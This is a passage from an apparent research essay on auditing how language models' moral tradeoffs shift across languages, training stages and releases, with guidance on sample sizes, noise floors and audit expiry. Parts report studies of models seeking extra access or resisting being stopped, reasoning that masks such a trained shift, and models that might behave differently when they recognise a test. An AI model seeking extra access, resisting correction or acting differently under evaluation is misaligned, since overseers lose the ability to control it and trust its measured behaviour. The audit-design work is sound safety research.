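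The audit covers only open models of up to 12 billion parameters. It supports the modest conclusion that a score describes only the release tested, which would apply to moral tests too. It does not show whether moral weightings change as much as these benchmark scores, but the contrast between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggests that this depends on the model.

### The stage of training at which values shift

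None of these comparisons shows what happened inside the developers' companies between releases. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained models themselves and checked the models' values along the way. They started with four small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families that had learned only to continue text. They then took these models through the two usual stages of further training: supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, followed by preference training on pairs of answers.

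At regular intervals, the researchers asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral. They measured drift as the probability of a stance after a stage of training minus its probability before. Because each stance concerns a single issue, the results show how training can change a model's expressed values, but not directly how the model would weigh one life against another.

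Supervised fine-tuning set most of the stances, and did so early. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 points in the smaller Llama model, and most of that change came in the first tenth of the training. Training the same model on another collection, Alpaca, raised its support for immigration by 15 points and left neutrality almost unchanged. The data had similar leanings, with about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca supportive.

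People use both collections to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them opinions. A developer who swaps one general-purpose set of examples for another could therefore change a model's moral answers without intending to, and perhaps without noticing. A refusal policy can also spread from one model to others through training data. Bhatia and colleagues suspect that WildChat's neutrality comes from GPT-3.5's tendency to decline to take sides, and the models trained on WildChat learned to do the same.

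Preference training usually had a smaller effect. The researchers compared three common methods, PPO, DPO and SimPO. The table shows how many points each added to the share of supportive answers when the models trained on UltraFeedback, a popular collection of preference pairs.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

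Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which is fair for only some cells of the table. SimPO's 27-point shift on climate change is larger than Alpaca's 15-point increase in support for immigration. Neutral answers also became less common in all nine cases, by 5 to 24 points. Even ordinary preference data may therefore make a model more likely to take a side, which matters for any test that counts only clear answers.

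The changes were probably small because the two answers in a pair usually express similar values and differ in length, tone or style. To test this, the researchers had another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. The effect of training on these pairs varied widely by method. When the supportive answer was always preferred, support for immigration in the smaller Llama model rose by 53 points with DPO, 15 with SimPO and 0 with PPO.

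The mathematics of each method helps explain the difference. PPO trains the model to maximise

average reward − *β* × (distance from the fine-tuned model)

where the reward is a score for how good an answer is, and *β* sets the penalty for moving away from the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning. With a large *β*, the stances hardly move. DPO has no separate reward score. It raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, always relative to the fine-tuned model, and it works best when the model already leans towards the preferred answer. When the preferred answers opposed immigration, DPO moved the model only part of the way. SimPO drops the comparison with the fine-tuned model, but its training signal fades once the preferred answer is ahead by a fixed margin.

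Two developers could therefore use the same preference data and end up with models with different values. A single developer could also get different results from one release to the next by changing the method or the size of *β*.

Bhatia and colleagues used models of no more than 8 billion parameters and did not study pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, in which a model learns from its main collection of text. But they point to later work by Engels and colleagues, who reported that supervised fine-tuning also drives the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini. If that holds more widely, a new set of example answers is a more likely cause of a changed moral weighting than a new round of preference training.

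### Which causes outsiders can separate

Successive releases differ in many ways at once. Fan and colleagues list the training text, the instruction examples, how the model splits text into pieces, and often its size, but do not say which of these changed the scores. Kirgis likewise says he cannot tell which stage of training produced the differences he found, although the grouping by developer would fit a cause in the later stages.

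Causes that act when a model answers, such as hidden instructions in the system prompt, are easier to isolate because an outsider can change them while the release stays the same. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted its ethical verdicts more than any other model in a test called Philosophy Bench when the system prompt told it to follow rules or to weigh consequences. Moral instructions of any kind also made it refuse more often. A company could therefore change its chatbot's verdicts by rewriting the system prompt, without retraining the model. Researchers can rule this out by sending questions straight to the model with no system prompt, as Himmelreich did.

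The effect of reasoning can be isolated only by running the same release with and without it, which was possible for some of the models in Huang's tests. GPT-4o and o1-mini also differ in how OpenAI trained them, so a higher rate of utilitarian answers in that comparison could come from the reasoning itself or from the training that taught the model to reason.

| Possible cause of a change | What an outsider can do | What remains mixed together |
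|---|---|---|
| Refusal policy | count refusals separately and ask in several wordings | the choices a model would have made in the cases it still refuses |
| Reasoning before answering | switch reasoning on and off within one release | the effect of having been trained to reason |
| Hidden instructions | send the question without a system prompt | safety filters and other software around the model |
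| Fine-tuning and preference training | compare the copies from each stage, if the developer publishes them | everything, if the developer publishes only the final model |
| Training text | compare the models before any fine-tuning, if published | size, design and the text itself |

Whether outsiders can check the last two rows depends on what the developer publishes. The makers of OLMo, for instance, publish copies of their models from several stages of training, so anyone can give each copy the same dilemmas and see where a preference first appears. For closed models such as GPT and Gemini, outsiders can detect that a weighting changed and rule out some explanations, but they cannot attribute what remains to a particular stage. An experiment like the one by Bhatia and colleagues shows what effect a cause can have, but not whether it had that effect in a particular company's update.

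Outsiders also need access to both releases to compare them. OpenAI has retired o1-mini, so Himmelreich had to use o3-mini, its closest successor. He could not check whether o1-mini would have answered differently under his other wordings.

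## Whether shifting answers leave any values to audit

If a model's moral weightings shift with the prompt language and the model version, it may not have any values for an auditor to find. In tests by Jin and colleagues, a GPT model chose to save a boy when prompted in German and an elderly man when prompted in Chinese. An auditor could report that the model favours the young, that it favours the old, or that it has no real preference about age. Which report is right depends on why the answers differ, and there are four main explanations.

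| Explanation | What the German and Chinese answers would mean | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stable values, imperfectly measured | The model has one weighting of age, and at least one answer misrepresents it | The languages still differ after careful measurement, by much more than paraphrases do |
| Products of the test | The design of the question created both preferences | Very different tests, and measurements inside the model, point to the same weighting |
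| Values that depend on context | The model follows a stable rule, and language is one of its inputs | The pattern found in a language fails to predict answers to new dilemmas in that language |
| Lack of skill | The model misread or misreasoned in at least one language | The difference persists in languages that the model demonstrably handles well |

More than one explanation can be true, since a model might misread Zulu and follow a stable rule in Chinese.

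The disagreement is partly about what "value" means. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's values as a "latent and stable preference structure" that shows in its judgments across diverse contexts. By that definition, a preference for the young that reverses in Chinese is not a value. A looser definition would include any regularity that predicts the model's choices, so a preference that holds only in German would still be worth measuring.

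### The argument from coherence

Mazeika and colleagues argue that models have values because their choices are consistent with one another, and increasingly so in larger models. One sign of this consistency is the absence of cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so that no ranking fits its choices. Two of the eight possible patterns of choice across these three comparisons are cycles, so a model choosing at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. Across 23 models, the rate of cycles fell sharply with scale, to below 1% in the largest.

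The choices had other kinds of structure too. In larger models, the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Larger models also tended to value a situation according to what it was likely to lead to. This pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, for example by making hard work reduce the chance of a promotion. An arbitrary ranking of phrases probably wouldn't have all these properties.

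But a lack of cycles is weak evidence on its own. A program that always picked the alphabetically first option would never produce a cycle either. A model could also rank outcomes by how good they sound, without tending to act on the ranking.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether such rankings affect what models do. Seven models chose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries, and utilities fitted to some of these choices predicted 94.4% of the rest. Each model was then asked to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Three judge models compared the entries without seeing what was at stake.

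| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the entry written with the change |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in the description of the writer | 61.2% |
| An added appeal to make an effort | 76.8% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The models did no better work for outcomes they had ranked highly, and the 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance. The appeal to make an effort shows that the models could have written better entries and that the judges would have noticed.

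This is a demanding test of whether a model has values. A human translator may care which charity benefits from a job and still translate equally well for all of them, and developers train models to be helpful whatever the task. The models did worse work when the outcome was harmful, which suggests that consequences can sometimes affect their work, although Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. They also cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals. A ranking may therefore predict what a model recommends even if it doesn't affect how well the model writes, and recommendations matter more in an audit of moral tradeoffs.

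### Two consistent rankings can contradict each other

A model whose answers are perfectly coherent in one language may still answer differently in another. Suppose a model ranks whom to save in German as boy, woman, elderly man, and in Chinese as elderly man, woman, boy. Each ranking is complete, because it orders every pair, and consistent, because it contains no cycle. A utility function would fit either ranking perfectly, but one ranking reverses every pair in the other. An auditor who pooled the answers would find that the model chose each side of a pair 50% of the time, and could wrongly conclude that it was indifferent.

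Pooling three languages can even produce a cycle that none of them contains:

| Language | Saved first | Saved second | Saved last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | boy | woman | elderly man |
| B | woman | elderly man | boy |
| C | elderly man | boy | woman |

The boy ranks above the woman in two of the three languages, the woman above the elderly man in two, and the elderly man above the boy in two. This is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory, in which a majority can have cyclic preferences even though no individual voter does. A model that produces cycles in a test that mixes languages can therefore still have consistent preferences within each language.

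Agreement between languages needs its own test, because high overall correlations, like those Mazeika and colleagues report for GPT-4o, are possible even when the order of some outcomes reverses. If 11 nationalities sat next to each other in a ranking of 500 outcomes, reversing their order would change only 55 of the 124,750 pairs, or 0.04%.

### Does the question create the preference?

Oh and Demberg, who found that small edits to prompts changed many answers, come closest to the view that the tests create the preferences. Llama 3 70B favoured humans over pets in one study and pets over humans in another, which also supports this view. If the model had a definite preference before the test, changing the answer format should not reverse it.

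A milder version of this view is that each kind of question measures something real, but the results don't carry over to other kinds. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines models that estimate a user's preferences from a written description. It tests whether a single stable utility, measured in dollars, could reproduce a model's numerical judgments across different prompts, and concludes that it could not. The same check would suit a model's own moral weightings, since a utility that fits one kind of question should also predict the answers to another.

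Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Staircase of Ethics*, changed the situation instead of the format. They gave nine models 3,302 dilemmas that escalate over five steps. In one example, someone who badly needs money finds a wallet, then a stranger claims it, then the stranger pulls out a knife. The researchers recorded which moral concern each choice served. At every step, all nine models chose care in roughly 63% to 74% of the cases where it was an option. Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference for fairness grew from about 53% to 68%.

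Wu and colleagues write that every model kept the direction of all its preferences, but in their own figures Claude 3.5 Haiku went from slightly favouring sanctity to slightly avoiding it. Each prompt contained the earlier steps and the model's choices in them, so some of the stability could come from models staying consistent with those choices. Still, the results suggest that strong preferences can persist through large changes in the story.

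They also describe the models' preferences among abstract values, such as care and fairness, as non-transitive. This is compatible with the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found in preferences among specific outcomes. A model can rank specific outcomes consistently and still have no fixed order for abstract values, because the stakes differ from story to story.

Measurements inside models are better evidence against the idea that tests create everything they measure. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two open models choose which of two tasks to complete, and calculated a utility for each task. They trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates a task's utility from the model's internal activity. On new tasks, the estimates correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.94 for Qwen3.5 122B.

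The researchers also used the probe to change the model's choices. When they pushed Gemma's internal activity toward higher utility for one task and lower utility for the other, it picked the first task about 99% of the time. Reversing the push reduced this to about 1%, and pushing in a random direction had no effect. Gemma's choices therefore depended on something inside the model that tracked its preferences, not just on the layout of the question. However, the tasks were things like maths and coding, so the experiment doesn't show that models have a similar internal weighting for age or nationality.

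Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, found separate internal directions for the moral concepts of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in 14 open models. Pushing along these directions shifted the models' moral judgments. These results count against the idea that models only imitate moral vocabulary. But the concepts alone don't reveal a model's tradeoffs, because a model needs a concept of loyalty to recognise disloyalty, however much weight it gives to loyalty.

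### Values that depend on context

A model could also have a stable rule that gives different answers in different contexts. The best-developed version of this idea concerns personas, the characters that a model can portray. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that models learn to simulate many characters from their training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Chinese text might bring out a somewhat different character than German text does. This goes beyond their proposal, but it would explain why one model can give two sets of answers.

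*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) helps separate two versions of this explanation. It defines a persona as having consistent values but not identical behaviour, like a person who writes formally at work and casually to friends. When Claude is warmer in Hindi and more rigorous in Russian, one character could be adjusting its manner. Saving the boy in German and the elderly man in Chinese is harder to describe as a change of manner. One character could do both if it valued following local custom, but in the survey studies, changing the language rarely brought answers closer to local opinion. The alternative is that each language brings out a character with different values.

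Gilg and colleagues tested how a change of character affects preferences inside the model. Their probe, trained on the default Assistant, scored harmless tasks above harmful ones, and this order reversed when they told Gemma to play an evil character. The evil character's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's, but the probe's predictions of the evil character's preferences correlated at +0.24 with the actual ones, so it picked up some of what the character being played favoured. The success was modest, since a correlation of 0.24 explains only about 6% of the variation.

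Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a hidden set of preferences shared by all the personas. If languages work like personas, there may be no "true" weighting behind a model's German and Chinese answers for an auditor to find. This remains a hypothesis, because they varied the persona but not the language.

Zhang and colleagues put 150,000 questions to each of 106 models. They concluded that answers vary around a stable centre, and that what a model expresses depends jointly on its training, the prompt and its reasoning. Finding a centre is weak evidence of a value, because any set of answers has an average. The average would count as a value only if it stayed the same, or moved predictably, when the context changed.

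The context explanation can fit almost any result, because any list of answers can pass for a rule with enough exceptions. An auditor can guard against this by estimating the weight a model gives to age from some Chinese dilemmas, in several wordings, and then using that weight to predict its answers to others. The changes in strictness that Li and colleagues found would fit a fairly simple rule. The language groups in the trolley tests seem to fit one less well, because they separate closely related languages.

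### Mistakes or different values?

Some language differences are plainly mistakes. In *One Model, Many Morals*, for example, the model's Arabic verdict about the trainer contradicted its own argument. If most differences were mistakes like this, they should be largest in the languages a model handles worst and shrink as models improve.

Misreading the dilemma can't fully explain the shifts, because Li and colleagues changed many verdicts by changing only the language of the reasoning and keeping the dilemma in English. Weaker reasoning in Chinese could still have contributed.

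Anthropic suggests a related cause. Training a model to express consistent values may work better in languages with more data. If so, a model could understand a Hindi dilemma perfectly and still answer it differently, and comprehension questions would not reveal the cause.

Internal measurements may help to separate these possibilities. In March 2026, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* called it an open question whether an internal direction found with English text could change a model's behaviour in another language. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) has since reported that directions found with Chinese text about social values also raised the models' scores in five other languages, which suggests that the models' representations of values are partly shared across languages.

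This makes it less likely that a model has a completely separate set of values for each language. It doesn't show that the weightings are equal, because the same internal direction could have a higher starting level in Chinese than in German. Researchers could measure that starting level for the same dilemmas in both languages. If the levels match but the verdicts differ, the difference probably arises later, when the model turns its assessment into an answer. If the levels differ, either the weighting or the model's reading of the dilemma has changed, and comprehension questions could help show which.

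### A new release is a different object

A reversal between releases raises a different problem from a reversal between languages, because it involves two models. When a model gives opposite answers in German and Chinese, a user can get either answer from that same model on the same day. Versions 001 and 002 of Gemini 1.5 Flash are separate models, so their opposite preferences about pedestrians don't make either version inconsistent, just as two judges who sentence differently can each be consistent.

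The change means an auditor cannot reuse the old result, because an audit of version 001 reveals little about how version 002 treats pedestrians. But the audit still describes version 001 accurately, and the reversal is not evidence that either version lacks values. Researchers would have to test each version's consistency separately to find out whether it has values.

Some changes between releases may be intentional. Anthropic says that each Claude model reflects a slightly different approach to character training. In its study of real conversations, Opus 4.6 leaned slightly towards deference and Opus 4.7 towards caution, a gap of 0.33 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one with Opus 4.6 about 59% of the time. The difference is real, though users would notice it only over many conversations, and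 it is not a sign that either model is unstable.

The argument is more complicated if values belong to the character instead of the files. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) treats personas as stable profiles that can be recognized on different occasions. If "Claude" is one such character, successive releases could be versions of it, and a preference that reversed between releases would be an inconsistency in Claude. It is still safer to audit each release separately, because every measured answer comes from a particular release.

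### What developers say they want

A difference between languages may or may not be a fault, depending partly on what the developer intended. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) says that Claude should have the values, knowledge and wisdom to be safe and beneficial "across all circumstances". This could mean giving every good the same weight in every language, or using the same sound judgment to reach different answers in different languages.

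In its study of languages, Anthropic says that the constitution does not specify how Claude's values should vary between languages, and that working out how they should would mean weighing the views of the people who speak each one. It also says that Claude's values vary "in ways we didn't deliberately choose", so the differences it found do not come from a policy of adapting to local norms.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how its models should behave, and the company expects to keep updating it, partly based on lessons from users around the world. A change between releases could therefore result from a change in the specification. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that people need clearer expectations about models, including "what tradeoffs they embody". A description of a model's tradeoffs is useful to someone who writes in Chinese only if it also holds in Chinese.

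These general aims don't settle whether a model that chooses to save the boy in German should also choose to save him in Chinese. An auditor can report that the answers differ, but needs a standard for how much a model's moral weightings may vary between languages before calling the difference a fault.

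## How an audit can be designed for answers that shift

Anthropic's constitution doesn't specify how far Claude's moral weightings may vary between languages, so an auditor has to choose a limit and write it into the claim before collecting any answers. To be testable, the claim has to specify the model release, the tradeoff, the languages and the largest acceptable difference, which "this model has consistent values" does not. For example, an auditor could claim that how often a particular snapshot saves the younger party differs by no more than 7 percentage points between German and Chinese. A stricter limit would require more answers.

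Writing the claim down first also stops the auditor from measuring six preferences in ten languages and then presenting the largest gap as the finding. Fan and colleagues named one main comparison in their audit of twelve open-model checkpoints and treated the others as exploratory.

### Recording which model answered

The next step is to fix the snapshot and its settings. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) shows how hard this can be with a closed model. In September 2025, the study asked four models whether to invest in a startup, and how much, varying only the founder's name and university. A year later, only one of the models, the GPT-4.1 snapshot of April 14, 2025, was still available under the same name through the same service.

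GPT-4.1's answers changed between the two years, even though the prompts were identical. In the second year, it still gave more money to founders from elite universities, but this premium was about a fifth smaller, and a premium for founders with French names had disappeared. The nine effects Facchini tested differed significantly between the two years as a group, but no single effect did under the strictest test.

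The 2025 records also have a gap. Facchini's program did not save the model name that the provider returned with each answer, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far. Only the old program code shows which model answered. An auditor can avoid this problem by saving the following with every answer:

- the model name requested and the name returned;
- the time and the service used;
- the full prompt, including any system prompt;
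- the temperature, reasoning setting and length limit.

The auditor should also ask the questions in random order, with the languages mixed. Facchini sent six different startup pitches to every model in the same sequence, so a difference between pitches could partly reflect a change in the model's behaviour over time. An auditor who asks all the German questions in the morning and all the Chinese ones in the afternoon would have the same problem.

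### Crossing languages with wordings

The auditor then gives the model every dilemma in every language, using several wordings per language and both option orders. With these answers, the auditor can compare how much the model's answers vary between languages with how much they vary between wordings of one language.

Rewording or translating a dilemma can accidentally change it. *The Wording Effect* (2026), a study of reworded maths and factual questions, screens every new version before testing models on it, by checking that a reader who never saw the original would reach the same answer. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answer, so an auditor could instead ask native speakers who is in danger, how many people there are and what each option would do to them. The speakers could also flag words that sound insulting or odd. The model should answer the same factual questions in a separate conversation,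 to show whether it understood each version.

### Checking the test on an unchanged model

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) proposes a way to measure how precise such a test is. It covers changes in a model's disposition, or stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests. It doesn't test moral tradeoffs or compare languages, but most of the method would carry over.

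Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether a model would take more access than its task needs, and 30 about whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each question has six paraphrases. A third set contains 35 harmful requests. Another language model classifies the answers, and the score is the percentage labeled aligned. An answer is aligned if the tested model declines the extra access, accepts being stopped or modified, or refuses the harmful request.

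The method begins with a null test, in which each version of a model answers every question twice. The true difference between the two rounds is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Across 40 model versions and settings, the self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points between rounds. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

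The method also needs to be tried on shifts of known size, to confirm that the test detects them. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on answers to 6,000 medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers varied between copies, from none to all, while the questions and the amount of training stayed the same. A working test should show a larger shift as the harmful share grows. For a moral audit, researchers could train copies of an open model on dilemmas in which a known share of the answers favour the elderly, then check whether the test results put the copies in order of that share.

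When a test finds no change, Kaplan reports how large a change it could have missed. This bound is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% confidence interval. Suppose an auditor measures a 2-point difference between German and Chinese with a standard error of 2.5 points. The 90% interval runs from −2.1 to +6.1, so the bound is 6.1 points and the model meets the 7-point limit. If the measured difference were 4 points, the interval would reach 8.1. The difference would still not be statistically significant, but the auditor could not certify that it was within the limit.

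Kaplan also found that the classifier accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the self-interest comparisons, and the models' own randomness for most of the rest. Asking more questions therefore improves precision more than using a better classifier would. Forced choices are even easier to score, because a program only has to read a letter or a number.

The scoring method can matter much more in other tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) repeated two benchmarks on the same models. The typical model's results changed between runs on 2.8% of items with a stable scoring method, and on 25% with one that was sensitive to small differences near a cut-off, although the second benchmark also used different questions. An auditor therefore has to measure this variation with the same questions and scoring as the audit.

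### A change that reasoning can hide

Kaplan's most surprising result concerns Qwen, which can write out its reasoning before it answers. The table shows the change in Qwen's self-interest score, in percentage points, compared with a copy trained only on correct medical advice. A negative number means that the model more often sought extra resources or access, or hedged about doing so.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off |
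|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the copy trained on 75% harmful answers scored almost the same as the copy trained on none, and Kaplan could rule out a difference of more than 3 points. With reasoning off, the same copy scored 30 points lower. Its internal activity had also moved 71% of the way towards that of the fully harmful copy. An auditor who tested only with reasoning on would have passed the model despite these large changes.

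Very little reasoning hid most of the shift. In a separate run, the 75% copy scored 23 points lower with no reasoning and 5 points lower after up to 256 tokens of its own reasoning, roughly a long paragraph. With meaningless filler of the same length, such as repeated dots, it scored 15 points lower. The filler result is less certain, but it suggests that most of the reduction in the drop comes from the content of the reasoning.

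Kaplan considers several explanations. The medical examples contained no reasoning, so the training may have changed mainly how Qwen answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also restore the influence of the developer's original safety training. With reasoning on, nearly all answers were already aligned, so the scores had little room to differ. This ceiling explains part of the effect, but it can't account for a 30-point gap.

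The experiment used two small models and deliberately harmful training, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary update hides a change in this way. It is still a good reason to test moral tradeoffs with reasoning both on and off, especially since Mazeika reports that reasoning moves exchange rates closer to 1. Outsiders can't always run both tests, since Facchini notes that users can't switch off reasoning in Gemini 3.7 Flash or 3.8 Flash. An audit of such a model can cover only its answers with reasoning on, and the auditors should state this limit.

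### How many answers the audit needs

A test with 80% power finds a real difference of the chosen size four times out of five. With the usual 5% false-positive rate, this requires the difference to be 2.8 times its standard error. If *p* is the preference share and *d* the difference to detect, the number of independent answers needed in each language is:

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (2.8 / *d*)²

Detecting a 7-point difference near a share of 50% takes 0.5 × (2.8 / 0.07)², or 800, answers per language. Detecting half that difference would take four times as many.

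Ten languages form 45 pairs. If the auditor tests every pair at the 5% level, about two will appear to differ by chance. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% by 45, so each pair is tested at about the 0.1% level. This raises the multiplier from 2.8 to 4.1 and the requirement to about 1,700 answers per language. Comparing English with each of the other nine languages takes only nine tests and about 1,330 answers per language.

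Paraphrases do not count as independent answers. A model that saves the boy in one wording of a dilemma will probably save him in the next, so the second answer adds little new information. If each dilemma has *m* wordings and the answers to them have a correlation of *r*, the number of answers needed grows by this factor:

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

With six wordings and a correlation of 0.4, the factor is 3, the highest that Kaplan found. An auditor who puts 134 dilemmas to a model in six wordings collects 804 answers, but they carry only as much information as 268 independent ones. The smallest difference the test could reliably detect is then 12 points, rather than the 7 it would be if all 804 answers were independent. In Facchini's data, each test of a model used 5,400 answers but only 36 founder names. The fall in GPT-4.1's premium for elite universities was significant when the analysis treated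 the answers as independent, but not when it treated the names as the independent units.

Pairing lowers the cost. If the model answers the same dilemmas in both languages, the auditor can compare the two answers to each dilemma, and differences in difficulty between dilemmas cancel out. The number of dilemmas needed then depends on the flip rate *f*, the share of dilemmas whose answer differs between the languages:

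*n* = (*f* − *d*²) × (2.8 / *d*)²

At a flip rate of 20%, close to what Farid and colleagues found between English and Spanish or Chinese, about 310 dilemmas are enough. If answers in the two languages were unrelated, the flip rate would be about 50% and pairing would barely reduce the number of dilemmas needed.

| Design | One pair of languages | All 45 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Different dilemmas in each language | 800 | 1,700 |
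| Same dilemmas, 20% flip rate | 310 | 670 |

These figures assume that the dilemmas are the only source of uncertainty. Many tests put the same opening sentence and final question around every dilemma in a language. If the German version of that template makes the model more likely to favour the elderly man, it does so in every German dilemma, and adding dilemmas doesn't remove the effect. Suppose that changing the template within one language typically moves the preference share by 5 points. With *w* templates per language, the difference between two languages then has a standard error of at least 5 × √(2/*w*) points. Detecting a 7-point difference would take at least eight templates per language.

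A full design with 670 dilemmas, ten languages, eight templates, two option orders, two repeats, and reasoning both on and off needs about 430,000 answers. That is less than a third of the 1.35 million prompts Huang sent. Giving each dilemma only two of the eight templates would reduce the total to about 107,000.

### The range and the worst language

An average across languages can hide the most important result. A model that saves the younger party in 73% of dilemmas in each of nine languages and 43% in a tenth has an average of 70%, even though it favours the older party in the tenth language. The audit report should therefore give the share and refusal rate in each language, the range of shares, and the language whose share is furthest from the others.

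The auditor needs a separate estimate of how large the range would be by chance alone, because the highest and lowest of ten results partly reflect luck. With 800 independent answers per language, the range would average about 5 points even if all ten languages had the same true share, near 50%. The auditor can retest the most extreme language on new dilemmas. Kaplan did something similar after a preliminary run in which the self-interest score fell by about 18 points. With new questions, it fell by 12 points.

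The same preliminary run shows how a combined score can hide a change. Across all seven tendencies that Kaplan measured, the overall score fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise. An average over age, gender, species and social status could also hide a reversal in one of them.

### When the result expires

An audit needs to state when its result expires because the provider can change which model a name refers to. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Facchini, Google announced this in its changelog, but the model's response didn't indicate the change. A company that kept using the old name would have received answers from a model its auditor had never tested.

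Notice periods don't solve the problem. Facchini found stated periods of up to six months, but none for Google's stable models. In the two cases where policy could be compared with practice, Mistral and OpenAI each gave three months' notice instead of the stated six. None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model.

A fixed expiry date is not enough either. Claude Fable 5.1's premium for elite founders grew by about a quarter in five weeks, from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, although Facchini's settings had not changed. The cause is unknown. A result should therefore expire on a set date or when any of these things happens first:

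- the provider replaces, redirects or retires the snapshot;
- the provider or user changes the reasoning setting, system prompt or safety filters;
- a regular check finds more changed answers than the noise floor allows.

The regular check can be a small set of the original prompts, including some close dilemmas, since those are the most sensitive to change. The number of changed answers that triggers an alarm has to depend on how often the model repeats its answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated 97.5% of its answers, so about 10 would change by chance in a check of 400 prompts. At GPT-5.6 Luna's repeat rate, about 58 would change. Forty changed answers would therefore be a clear warning for Claude Haiku 4.5, but fewer than expected by chance for GPT-5.6 Luna.

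*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports what might be a failed check, in which one model's results differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of items, compared with an estimated noise level of 2.0%. That estimate looks low, since the typical model was inconsistent with itself on 25% of items in the same benchmark. The evidence for a real change therefore depends on how stable this model normally was.

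### What a passing result would certify

An audit could certify that one model snapshot, tested on a stated date with stated settings, gave preference shares within 7 percentage points of each other in ten named languages. It could also certify a range for each share and show whether reasoning changed the result. If the previous release is still available, the auditor can put the same dilemmas to both releases and certify a limit on how much their shares differ.

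The audit could not show that the model's weighting is a good one, since a model that always sacrificed the elderly would easily pass a consistency test. Its result would not extend to other tradeoffs, untested languages, or decisions in real conversations. The audit would also fail entirely if the model recognised the test and behaved differently in it. Kaplan's questions were rated about 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like a test. More test-like questions did not show smaller shifts, but that is weak evidence about a model that deliberately conceals its behaviour.

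Findings about the direction of a bias may last longer than findings about its size. Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 of Facchini's main tests, which covered five providers and 13 months. Facchini therefore recommends auditing whole classes of models instead of single models. However, the new DeepSeek model had a larger gap than its predecessor in how often it funded the two groups (33 percentage points, up from 7) but a smaller gap in the amounts it gave to funded founders (about €9,000, down from about €30,000). An auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk. The reversal in Gemini 1.5 Flash is also a reason not to assume that the direction of a moral preference will survive an update.

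### System cards and audit laws

Developers already publish some of the necessary comparisons in system cards, which describe the tests run on a model at release. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 was substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model has "no new concerning alignment properties". That statement would be more informative if it included a limit on how large a change the tests could have missed.

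Some developers also report results by language or compare themselves with competitors. The contents list of another Anthropic card includes separate sections on factual honesty in several languages and on political bias. A test of factual honesty can show that a model knows less in Hindi, but not whether it weighs lives differently there. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported Anthropic's scores for political even-handedness, which included 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 89% for GPT-5. Without a noise floor, it is hard to tell whether the 3-point gap between Claude and Gemini reflects a real difference.

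None of these examples tests how moral tradeoffs vary by language. Anthropic's July 2026 study of real conversations compared both languages and models, but it measured qualities such as warmth and caution. A system card would come closer to the audit described here if it gave preference shares on the same dilemmas in each supported language, for both the new release and the previous one.

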